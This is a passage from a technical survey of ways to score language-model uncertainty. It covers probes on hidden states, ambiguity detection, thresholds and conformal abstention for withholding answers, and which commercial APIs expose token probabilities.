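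Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither training nor a larger model. They gave the model a possible continuation, as if from another document, and then repeated the original text. They expected the model to copy the suggestion more readily when it lacked knowledge. The AUROC was 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, with LLaMA 30B providing the labels, but only 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia models. Each suggested continuation needs another forward pass, so this is not a single-pass method.

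### Testing scores on questions with several right answers

To measure the two parts separately, researchers need to know the distribution over right answers. Tomov and colleagues estimated it from how often each right answer appears in Wikipedia alongside the question's keywords. For a request to name one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33.

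They applied this to two existing datasets. AmbigQA consists of real search queries that annotators marked as having one or several plausible interpretations. MAQA contains questions with several right answers, such as the components of the fire triangle, which need no clarification because any of the answers will do. The resulting datasets are AmbigQA\*, with 2,553 questions, and MAQA\*, with 468.

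The researchers tested each score on base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They measured how often the score ranked a question with more epistemic uncertainty above one with less, so 0.5 is chance, as with AUROC. The table shows the averages over the six models. The researchers trained the probes at the prompt's last token to predict the epistemic part of the uncertainty directly.

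| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Semantic entropy does much worse on questions with several right answers. The gap was wider in larger models. From Gemma 3 1B to 27B, its score on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 to 0.93, while its score on MAQA\* fell from 0.69 to 0.52. This is probably because a larger model knows more, so when its answers vary, the question is more likely to have several right ones.

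The probes also did worse, but on MAQA\* the linear probe beat semantic entropy for all six models, by 4 to 7 points. In a two-class version (high or low epistemic uncertainty), the linear probe for Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.69 on MAQA\*, compared with 0.56 for semantic entropy. On AmbigQA\*, semantic entropy did better, with 0.75 to the probe's 0.64. Tomov and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain no information beyond the answer distribution, but the MAQA\* results suggest they may contain some. With only 468 questions, MAQA\* is also too small to test well what a probe could learn.

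Their definition of epistemic uncertainty is questionable too. A model that always answers "Elsa" is right every time, but its distribution doesn't match the Wikipedia shares. Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to answers that never appear in the samples, which makes this model's epistemic uncertainty about 0.87 nats. A model that gave the only right answer to a trivia question 42% of the time would get the same value. The results therefore show that common scores don't measure distance from the Wikipedia shares. They don't show that the scores fail to detect wrong answers.

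This problem probably affects tuned models most. Tomov and colleagues found that tuned models' entropy was zero for most questions, even those with several right answers. If a tuned model answers "1945" every time someone asks when the war ended, sampling won't reveal that the question is ambiguous.

*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original dataset, compared how well uncertainty scores detect errors on questions with one answer and on questions with several. The AUROC fell much more between the two on its own world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA. The paper's explanation is that even an ambiguous question usually asks for a single answer. A model that settles on one interpretation will vary its answers only if it is unsure of the answer under that interpretation.

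Total uncertainty may be the right measure for deciding whether to answer at all. If half of the users who ask when the war ended mean the Second World War, "1945" has only a 50% chance of being the answer a user wants, even if the model can correctly date the end of every war. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) takes this approach. It samples both interpretations and answers, then bases confidence on the final answers, regardless of which interpretation led to each.

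*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) summarises the results of that work. Confidence based on sampling was better calibrated on ambiguous questions than the probability of an answer, but attempts to predict from the model's outputs whether a question was ambiguous barely beat chance. Sampling can therefore help a system decide not to answer, but it doesn't show whether the system should ask for clarification or search.

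### Clarifying the question and measuring what disagreement remains

A system can separate the two parts by changing the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a method in which a language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under test answers each version several times. If *p*ₘ is the distribution of answers to version *m*, and *p̄* is the average over all *M* versions, the uncertainty splits into

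$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{between versions (aleatoric)}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{within versions (epistemic)}}.$$

Suppose that, of ten clarified versions of the war question, five are about the Second World War, three about the First World War and two about the Vietnam War. The model gives one date for each war, so all 1.03 nats of disagreement lie between versions. For the painter, the clarified versions only reword the question, and the model gives the same mixture of three dates for each one, so all 1.03 nats lie within versions.

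A question can have both kinds of uncertainty. If it asks for the birth year of an architect whose surname is equally likely to mean either of two people, and the model is split evenly between two years for each, the total entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, provided all four years differ. Naming the architect removes half of it.

The paper used the aleatoric part to predict which AmbigQA questions are ambiguous, and concluded that separating the parts was important because most of the other methods used total uncertainty. The result depends on the model that writes the clarifications. If none of them mention the Vietnam War, the method misses that interpretation. Clarifying a request to name any component of the fire triangle also can't remove the disagreement between answers, so the method would wrongly attribute it to a lack of knowledge.

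With five clarified versions of a question and ten answers to each, the system generates 50 answers, five times as many as ordinary semantic entropy. A probe could limit this sampling to training. We would calculate both parts of the uncertainty for each training question, then fit a linear regression to predict each part from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The sources discussed here don't test such a probe.

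Labelling 2,000 questions this way would take 100,000 answers, and using fewer would bias the labels. Suppose each of five reworded painter questions gets only two answers. Small samples make entropy look too low, so the entropy within each version would average 0.43 nats, while the entropy of all ten answers together would average about 0.92. More than half of the apparent uncertainty would then lie between versions, even though the question isn't ambiguous. A probe trained on these labels would tend to mistake missing knowledge for ambiguity.

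### Probes that detect ambiguity directly

A probe can be trained to detect ambiguity without sampled answers if people have labelled which questions are ambiguous. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions for tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Each probe read the hidden state averaged over the prompt's tokens. The probes were 91% to 95% accurate on AmbigQA and 94% to 97% accurate on SituatedQA, whose questions depend on a time or place. Probes that read only one component of the hidden state for Mistral and Gemma, or three for Llama, were nearly as accurate.

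These figures almost certainly overstate how well the probes detect ambiguity. The clear questions were ambiguous ones rewritten to be more specific, so "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" The rewritten questions contain more detail and are usually longer, and a probe could do well by detecting either difference. Accuracy levelled off before the fifth layer, which also suggests that the probes relied on a question's wording rather than on what it leaves open.

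Averaging the hidden states could make length especially easy to detect. In many language models, the first token has extremely large values in a few components. If one component is 600 at the first token and near zero elsewhere, its average is about 60 for a ten-token question and 40 for a fifteen-token one. This average depends almost entirely on length, which might explain why one component was enough and why the same components worked on both datasets. A classifier that uses only the number of tokens would test this.

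Zhang and colleagues checked their probes on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which they assumed were mostly clear, and the probes classified 89% to 98.5% as clear. But trivia questions are often long and detailed, so a probe that measured length could also pass this check. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimated that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. If that is right, the Mistral probe that classified only 1.5% as ambiguous must have missed at least 90% of the ambiguous questions.

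The researchers also changed the chosen components while the models processed ambiguous questions that they had all originally answered. After the change, the models declined or asked for clarification in 12% to 52% of cases. The components can therefore affect whether a model answers, but they may not represent ambiguity, because the same change might also make a model decline clear questions.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues provide a fairer test, because they compare ambiguous and unambiguous questions as people originally wrote them. On AmbigQA, classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states at the answer's last token had AUROCs of 0.71 for the last layer and 0.73 for a middle layer, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. Hidden states seem to help identify ambiguous questions, but far less than the 91% accuracy for the same model suggests. On TriviaQA, the hidden-state classifiers scored only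 0.54 and 0.56. The TriviaQA labels came from a language model and seem unreliable. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 48% of the questions were labeled ambiguous, three times the share given in its text.

Even 0.73 could partly reflect question type, since questions about sports results, for example, often leave out the year. A classifier trained on the question's text alone, like the one Seo and colleagues used for correctness, would show how much the hidden states add. If it did equally well, a system could detect ambiguity without access to the model's hidden states.

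A better test set would separate ambiguity from length by including short, clear questions, such as "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", and long, ambiguous ones, such as "Who won the women's singles title at the Australian Open tennis tournament in Melbourne?", which omits the year. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) points out that AmbigQA doesn't mark which words are ambiguous, so it can't show whether a probe has found the source of the ambiguity.

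### Using ambiguity to predict errors

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested whether knowing that a question is ambiguous makes uncertainty scores more useful. They trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, then combined their outputs according to how likely the question was to be ambiguous. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3 14B. This ratio is 0 if withholding the riskiest answers works no better than withholding random ones, and 1 if the score ranks every wrong answer as riskier than every right one. Iterative prompting is a sampling method that tests whether earlier answers in the prompt change the model's later ones.

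| Dataset and uncertainty score | Score alone | With ambiguity labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores together | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the labels used to train the ambiguity classifier. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label, but that can't easily explain the result for iterative prompting on TriviaQA, where the labels didn't help at all and the predictions nearly tripled the ratio. More likely, the classifier's inputs, such as the hidden states or the other uncertainty scores, also contained information about errors, and its predictions reflected that information.

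The AmbigQA column with human labels therefore better shows what ambiguity itself contributes. In that column, the ratio rose by 0.05 for semantic entropy and by 0.02 for the six scores together. The researchers chose their network settings on the same questions they used for these results, so the true gains may be smaller.

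## Choosing a threshold for withholding answers

An uncertainty score only ranks answers, so a system needs at least one threshold to decide what to do with them. For example, it might withhold any answer that scores above 0.7. With two thresholds, it can show low-scoring answers as they are, withhold high-scoring ones, and flag the rest for the reader or look them up. If the question seems ambiguous, the system can ask the user what they meant.

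### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model generates 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the system uses a threshold that withholds 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. That removes 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so coverage is 80%. Of the 800 answers shown, 80 are wrong, so the selective risk is 10%, compared with 20% if the system showed every answer.

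Stricter thresholds catch more errors but also withhold more right answers:

| Wrong answers caught | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 200 | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 80% | 80 | 10% |
| 80% | 30% | 60% | 40 | 6.7% |
| 90% | 50% | 42% | 20 | 4.8% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. A random score would leave the error rate at 20% at any coverage, while a perfect score would reduce it to zero at 80% coverage. The score in the table has an AUROC of about 0.8, similar to that of semantic entropy on trivia questions. With this score, halving the error rate to 10% requires withholding 80 correct answers, and roughly halving it again requires withholding another 320.

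### The same threshold in a new domain

If π is the share of answers that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong answers the threshold catches and *b* the share of right answers it withholds, the error rate among the answers shown is

$$\frac{\pi(1-a)}{\pi(1-a)+(1-\pi)(1-b)}.$$

Suppose the system moves to a new domain where half of the model's answers are wrong. If the threshold still withholds 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the system gives 650 of every 1,000 answers, and 200 of those 650 (31%) are wrong, even though the score's AUROC is the same in both domains.

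A low error rate causes a different problem. If only 2% of the answers are wrong, the same threshold flags 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones. Readers who find that about nine out of ten warnings are false may start to ignore them.

In practice, *a* and *b* are also likely to change. Liu found that the average token entropy was lower on 100 HotpotQA questions (0.147) than on TruthfulQA (0.188), even though the model did worse on HotpotQA. A threshold chosen on TruthfulQA would therefore probably catch too few of the errors on HotpotQA.

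### Weighing an error against a refusal

One way to set a threshold is to compare costs. If a wrong answer costs *E* and a withheld answer costs *W*, showing an answer with probability *p* of being wrong has an expected cost of *pE*. It is better to withhold the answer when

$$p>\frac{W}{E}.$$

If a wrong answer is five times as bad as a withheld one, the system should withhold answers that have more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

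This rule needs a calibrated probability. Platt scaling, a common way to get one, uses graded answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities of error. Liu applied it to token entropy on TruthfulQA, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.182 to 0.021.

However, the calibrated probabilities barely helped to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), was 0.247. About 45% of the answers were wrong, so predicting 45% for every answer would have scored 0.248. With probabilities this close to 45%, withholding every answer with a predicted error probability above 20% would withhold nearly all of them.

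Calibration also depends on the error rate. When the share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 50%, the odds of an error rise from 1:4 to 1:1. If the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong answers are each distributed as before, the odds for each individual answer also rise fourfold. An answer with a 10% chance of being wrong on the old curve then has a 31% chance, and the 20% threshold should move down to about 6% on the old scale. Grading 100 answers from the new domain would be enough to estimate its error rate to within about 10 percentage points.

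A third option is to look up the answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10, a withheld answer 2 and a search 1. If 5% of answers are still wrong after a search, searching has an expected loss of 1.5. This is always better than withholding, and better than answering directly when the chance of error is above 15%. If 40% are still wrong after a search, the expected loss is 5, so withholding is better than searching.

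The right choice therefore depends on how much a search would help, which an uncertainty score may not predict. In Liu's HotpotQA test, giving the model supporting passages raised its average word-overlap score from 0.12 to 0.78, but token entropy was no better than chance at predicting which questions would benefit (AUROC 0.485). When passages help this much on average, it may be simpler to search for every question.

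### Fixing the coverage

Developers can also decide in advance what share of answers to withhold. If staff can check 200 of every 1,000 answers, developers can set the threshold at the 80th percentile of recent uncertainty scores. This method doesn't require graded answers or calibrated probabilities.

It also gives no control over the error rate. In the new domain, where 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, withholding 200 leaves at least 300 errors in 800 answers (37.5%), even if the uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Coverage alone won't reveal the change in error rate, so it makes sense to grade a sample of the answers shown.

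Tied uncertainty scores can make some coverage levels impossible. If 40% of questions have a semantic entropy of zero, the system must either answer all of them or withhold every answer, so no threshold gives a coverage between 0% and 40%. A probe on hidden states outputs continuous scores, so this problem rarely arises.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal risk control uses graded examples to choose a threshold that limits the rate of wrong answers. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it to language models. With a score that is higher for riskier answers, the procedure is as follows:

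1. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of questions that the system answers wrongly.
2. Collect *n* calibration questions with known answers from the same source as the questions users will ask. Don't use questions that helped to train the probe or choose its layer.
3. Let the model answer each question, then score and grade the answers.
4. For each possible threshold *t*, count the wrong answers that the system would show. Call this number *E*(*t*).
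5. Choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{E(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With 1,000 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the threshold can leave at most 49 errors, since (49 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is just under 0.05. In the earlier table, the threshold that leaves 40 errors would qualify, but the one that leaves 80 would not. The procedure would choose a threshold between them, with somewhat more than 60% coverage.

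The probability of answering the next question wrongly is at most α if the calibration questions and the next question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the next question is no more likely to produce an error than any of the others. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next answer is wrong.

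With a very small calibration set, the system can meet a strict target only by withholding every answer. With 15 questions and no errors, for example, the fraction is 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above a 5% target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that at this target the system withheld everything with 10 and 15 questions but could answer some questions with 20.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration questions, a 5% error rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a true rate of 6% wouldn't be surprising. A stricter method chooses a threshold that meets the target with, say, 95% probability. The simplest version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, would allow only 11 errors in the calibration answers instead of 49. An exact binomial calculation would allow about 38.

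### Errors among all questions and among those answered

The conformal guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. If the target is 5% and the system answers 40% of questions, up to 12.5% of the answers it shows could be wrong.

The method requires an error measure that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, such as the number of wrong answers shown. The error rate among the answers shown can rise. If the system shows ten answers and one is wrong, withholding a right answer raises the rate from 10% to about 11%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that an earlier method for limiting this rate could fail for that reason. One alternative is to calculate a confidence bound that holds for every candidate threshold at once, but this requires more calibration data or lower coverage.

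The experiments tested conformal abstention with Gemini Pro on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. One score was the number of ten additional samples that the model judged to match its answer. The other was the log-probability of the answer, which needs no extra samples. The table gives results for the largest calibration sets, with 3,200 puzzles or 800 trivia questions. The last column shows errors divided by the share of questions answered.

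| Dataset and target | Score | Withheld | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Matching samples | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 61% | 3.8% | 10% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Matching samples | 12% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Log-probability | 22% | 8.4% | 11% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Matching samples | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
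| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Matching samples | 12% | 14.2% | 16% |

The system met the target in every row, but its coverage varied widely. Conformal risk control works with any score, including a random one. If 20% of answers are wrong, a system with a random score could meet a 5% target by answering a quarter of the questions, and a better score would let it answer more.

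On TriviaQA, the stricter target made the system withhold far more answers, over half in total, but the error rate among the questions it still answered rose from 16% to 20%. That rise could be due to chance, because there were only 200 test questions. Even so, there is no sign of the drop one would expect from withholding so many answers.

Errors that the model repeats probably explain part of this. Another version of the score counted how many of the ten samples matched the answer. With this score and a 10% target, the system withheld every answer. More than 10% of all questions apparently had a wrong answer that matched all ten samples, so answering only when all ten matched would still have produced too many errors. A correctness probe might separate some of these errors from right answers, which would allow higher coverage under the same target.

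The researchers also tested stricter confidence bounds, but some of these results don't match the formulas. With ten calibration questions and no errors, the Hoeffding–Bentkus and relative-entropy bounds are 26% and 34%. Neither can meet a 10% target, so the system should withhold every answer, but the reported rates on Temporal Sequences are as low as 15% and 0.4%. The results in the table use the simpler method and don't have this problem.

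### Applying the guarantee to hidden-state scores

The conformal procedure doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so developers can use a probe's output in place of the sample count. The probe doesn't have to be calibrated, because only the order of its scores matters. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes conformal abstention as changing when a system withholds an answer without changing its answers. Developers can therefore easily add conformal abstention to an existing model and probe.

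Liu describes UniCR, a 2025 framework that combines several scores before applying conformal risk control. Liu points out that the result can only be as good as the scores.

Villani and colleagues use their Calibrated Entropy Score to test whether an answer's token entropies are consistent with those of correct answers. The threshold limits how often the system flags correct answers (the false-alarm rate), not the share of questions it answers wrongly. In the base-rate example, 10% or 31% of the answers shown can be wrong at the same 10% false-alarm rate.

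Their theory gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the answer, *d* is the model's vocabulary size, μ₀ is the mean token entropy of correct answers and μ is a higher value used to set the threshold. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and μ is 0.5 nats above μ₀, the formula guarantees only that the false-alarm rate for a 20-token answer is below 91%. The answer would need about 645 tokens to guarantee a rate below 5%. The actual rate may be much lower, but the guarantee is of little use for short answers. The guarantee also assumes that the token entropies within an answer are independent, which the researchers acknowledge isn't strictly true.

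### When the guarantee fails

The conformal guarantee no longer holds if live questions differ from the calibration questions. For example, if developers calibrate the threshold that leaves 80 errors per 1,000 questions asked and then use it in the domain where half the answers are wrong, the system makes 200 errors per 1,000. Developers may not be able to detect this increase from the scores, so they need to keep grading a sample of live answers.

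Changes to the model or prompt can also break the guarantee, because both affect hidden states. Users can break it too if they rephrase withheld questions until they get an answer. The live questions will then include a larger share of difficult questions, each with several chances to get past the threshold.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the answers are graded. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers to the Temporal Sequences puzzles by hand and found that a common word-overlap measure had graded 45 of them wrongly. They then had the model rate how similar each answer was to the reference, and chose a cut-off for that rating that left only four grades wrong. They calculate that the true error rate could still be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one. The 3.5% error rate in the table could therefore be as high as 8.5%, above the 5% target.

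### Stopping an answer partway through

Obeso and colleagues tested withholding answers on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, using their token-level probes with adapters. If any token's score exceeded the threshold, the system stopped writing and replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know".

Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions, and fewer than 30% of its attempts were right. Lower thresholds made the system attempt fewer questions and get a larger share of them right. Obeso and colleagues found the same pattern in every model they tested. However, reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider too large a loss for practical use.

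The high error rate makes this a hard test. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would attempt about 800 and get at least 560 wrong. A threshold that withheld 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones would still leave an error rate of about 51%. Lowering the error rate to 10% while keeping half of the right answers would require withholding about 98% of the wrong ones. The probe could be more useful on questions the model usually gets right.

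A rule based on the highest token score also needs a different threshold for long answers. If each token in a correct answer has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the system would withhold 10% of correct 20-token answers but 63% of correct 200-token answers. For long text, it seems better to flag or remove the doubtful detail than to withhold the whole answer.

### Withholding answers to mathematics problems

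Liu tested withholding on 500 GSM8K mathematics problems, using the token entropy of a single answer from Qwen3 14B. This score comes from the output probabilities rather than hidden states, but the trade-off is the same. The table converts Liu's percentages into numbers of answers:

| Score used to withhold | Coverage | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 | 78 | 84.4% |
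| Token entropy | 80% | 400 | 45 | 88.7% |
| Token entropy | 50% | 250 | 17 | 93.2% |
| Token entropy | 30% | 150 | 12 | 92.0% |
| Answer length | 50% | 250 | 10 | 96.0% |

The first 100 answers withheld by token entropy include 33 errors, the next 150 include 28, and the next 100 include 5. By the earlier rule, withholding the first group is worthwhile if an error is at least about 3 times as bad as a withheld answer. That ratio rises to about 5 for the second group and 20 for the third. The accuracy at 50% coverage alone doesn't show how quickly the benefit shrinks as more answers are withheld.

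Answer length had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.724 for the best token entropy measure, and it needs no access to the model's probabilities. Adding entropy to length improved the AUROC by only 0.002. A system that only needs to decide which answers to withhold can use length even though Liu calls it a measure of difficulty rather than uncertainty. Liu's text is inconsistent about whether wrong answers tend to be longer or shorter, so anyone using length would need to check which is true first.

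Answer length was nearly useless on TruthfulQA, and other scores helped little. On 401 questions, using token entropy and two embedding-based scores to withhold half of the answers raised accuracy on the rest from 55.1% to 61.0%. Developers should therefore plot a risk–coverage curve for their intended task, with answer length as a baseline, before choosing a score or a threshold.

### Before or after the answer

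Declining questions before answering them saves more computation when the answers would be long. If a system declines a fifth of its questions and prompts have 200 tokens, it processes about 2% fewer tokens when answers have 20 tokens, and 18% fewer when they have 2,000. The percentage reduction in running time is larger, because the model generates answer tokens one by one, which takes longer per token than processing the prompt.

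Checking the finished answer uses more information, but the model has to generate the whole answer first. Stopping partway through, as Obeso and colleagues do, avoids generating the rest, but if the interface displays text as the model writes it, the user may already have read part of the answer.

When a model declines before generating an answer, developers also can't tell how many of the withheld questions it would have got right. They can estimate this by generating and grading answers to a small random sample of those questions, and they need these grades to notice when a threshold has become too strict.

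A system could also use both checks, with a lenient threshold on the prompt to decline only the least promising questions and a second threshold on the answers to the rest. The two thresholds interact, so developers should choose them together. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* proposes a way to set two parameters from one calibration set, which might be suitable here.

### Who loses right answers

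In the first example, the system withholds 80 of 800 right answers, or 10%, but these may not be spread evenly among users. Suppose 700 of the right answers are about common topics and 100 are about obscure ones. If the system withholds 35 of the first group and 45 of the second, the overall rate is still 10%, but people who ask about common topics lose 5% of their right answers, while people who ask about obscure ones lose 45%.

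If the score responds to unfamiliar material, a patient with a rare disease might often get no answer even when the model has the right one, and might also have fewer other places to ask. The conformal guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it limits wrong answers averaged over all questions, not how many right answers the system withholds.

Some groups may even be better off without the threshold. Liu divided TruthfulQA into 24 categories and found that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.40 in half of them. In those categories, right answers tended to have higher entropy than wrong ones, so withholding high-entropy answers would lower accuracy. The evidence is weak, because these categories contained a total of only 168 questions and some categories would fall below 0.5 by chance.

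Separate thresholds for different groups can help, but they generally can't equalize both the error rate and the share of right answers withheld. If the model gets 20% of answers wrong in one group and 50% in another, thresholds that withhold 10% of right answers in each group can leave error rates of 10% and 31% among the remaining answers. Lowering the second group's error rate to 10% with the same score requires withholding more of its right answers. Separate thresholds also require enough graded questions from each group, and these are hardest to find for rare topics.

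The threshold also depends on whose interests are counted. A company may get more blame for a wrong answer than for a refusal, while most of the inconvenience of looking elsewhere falls on the user. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to withhold too much. Showing a doubtful answer with a clear warning reduces this conflict if users can check the answer themselves. Otherwise, it is safer to pass the question to a person who can, provided that someone has time to answer it.

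## Who has the access a hidden-state score needs

Most customers of commercial language models receive the model's text, and sometimes the probabilities of its tokens, but not the hidden states that a probe reads. Without those states, a company can't compute the probe's score or set a threshold on it.

### Three levels of access

*OpenHalDet* groups its detectors by the access they need. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it.

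| What the user receives | Scores this permits | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Stated confidence, contradictions between samples, discrete semantic entropy, answer length | Any customer |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity, self-evaluation, length-normalised entropy, the standard form of semantic entropy | Customers of some services |
| Hidden states | SEPs, correctness probes, geometric scores such as EigenScore | The developer, and anyone running open weights |

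Stated confidence is the simplest text-only score. The user asks the model to state how sure it is, which requires no extra samples. In *OpenHalDet*, the results of this method varied strongly between tasks and models. The best result in the benchmark improved with more access to the model, but more access did not guarantee a better result.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has all three levels of access. Someone who rents the same model from a hosting company may receive only text, but can still recover the hidden states by running the exact prompt and answer through another copy of the model. One forward pass reproduces them, apart from small numerical differences, because they depend only on the weights and the tokens. The prompt must include any instructions that the hosting company adds.

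An outside auditor has whatever access the developer agrees to give. An ordinary customer account isn't enough to check a developer's claims about a hidden-state score. As a compromise, the auditor could submit test questions, receive each answer with the probe's score, then grade the answers and calculate the AUROC without seeing the hidden states or the weights. The questions would have to stay secret until the test, because a developer who had them in advance could train the probe on them.

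### Token probabilities at OpenAI and Google

Liu recommends token entropy partly because it works with any service that returns token probabilities, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. By late 2026, this was true of only some of OpenAI's models, and Google had withdrawn the feature from its newer ones:

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
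| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Yes, in customers' tests |
| Original GPT-5 models | No |
| Gemini 3.X | No |
| Gemini 2.5 | Customers' reports conflict |

The GPT-6 entries come from OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*. OpenAI tells developers to remove the settings that request token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow "none". The other three do, which implies that they return token probabilities when they answer without reasoning.

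For the GPT-5 models, the evidence comes from customers who tried requesting token log-probabilities ("logprobs") and posted their results on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a customer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini had to stop requesting logprobs and asked for another way to score confidence. A second user replied that none of OpenAI's reasoning models, starting with o1-preview, had offered them.

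Google introduced an option to return token probabilities and withdrew it within about a year. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the option in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI developers. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still listed it in December 2025 but no longer did by July 2026. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, customers reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned probabilities until the service abruptly began rejecting the requests. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. According to the reply, it was intended and applied to all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a customer in the earlier thread had lost them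 on 2.5 as well.

Liu cites no documentation for the claim about Anthropic and tested only open models, so the paper is weak evidence that Anthropic's service returns probabilities.

Neither OpenAI's guide nor Google's list of parameters includes an option that returns hidden states, or an uncertainty score computed from them.

OpenAI also tells developers to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on. A customer can still send GPT-6 Astra the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, but can't control how much they vary. The missing probabilities may matter less for reasoning models, because their written working makes the final answer's probability less informative.

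### Incomplete lists of probabilities

Services that return probabilities usually list only the most likely tokens at each step. One customer requested five from Gemini, and another requested twenty from GPT-5.4 mini. A short list doesn't affect perplexity, which uses only the probability of the token the model chose. But Liu and the Calibrated Entropy Score both use token entropy, which requires the whole distribution.

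Suppose the five listed tokens have a total probability of 0.9. The missing 0.1 adds 0.23 nats to the entropy if a single further token has all of it, but 1.38 nats if it is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. The customer can't tell which is closer to the truth. Treating the remainder as one token gives a consistent lower estimate, which may be good enough for ranking answers, but the customer would have to test it.

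In one customer's tests, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's probability but gave a server error whenever the customer requested two or more alternatives. With only the chosen token's probability, the customer could have computed perplexity but not token entropy. Another user later got twenty alternatives from GPT-5.4, so the errors may have been temporary.

### Reading a closed model's answers with an open model

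A customer who receives only text from a closed model can run its answers through an open model and train a probe on the open model's hidden states. Tan and colleagues used their verifier in the same way, but they combined it with a probe on the first model, which this customer cannot do. The customer can train the probe on the closed model's graded replies to questions with known answers.

The resulting score measures the reader model's assessment of the answer. It can't show how close the writer model came to giving a different answer, except where the wording reveals it. Using a separate reader can help with mistakes the writer model makes consistently, but it is a disadvantage when the writer model has information the reader model lacks.

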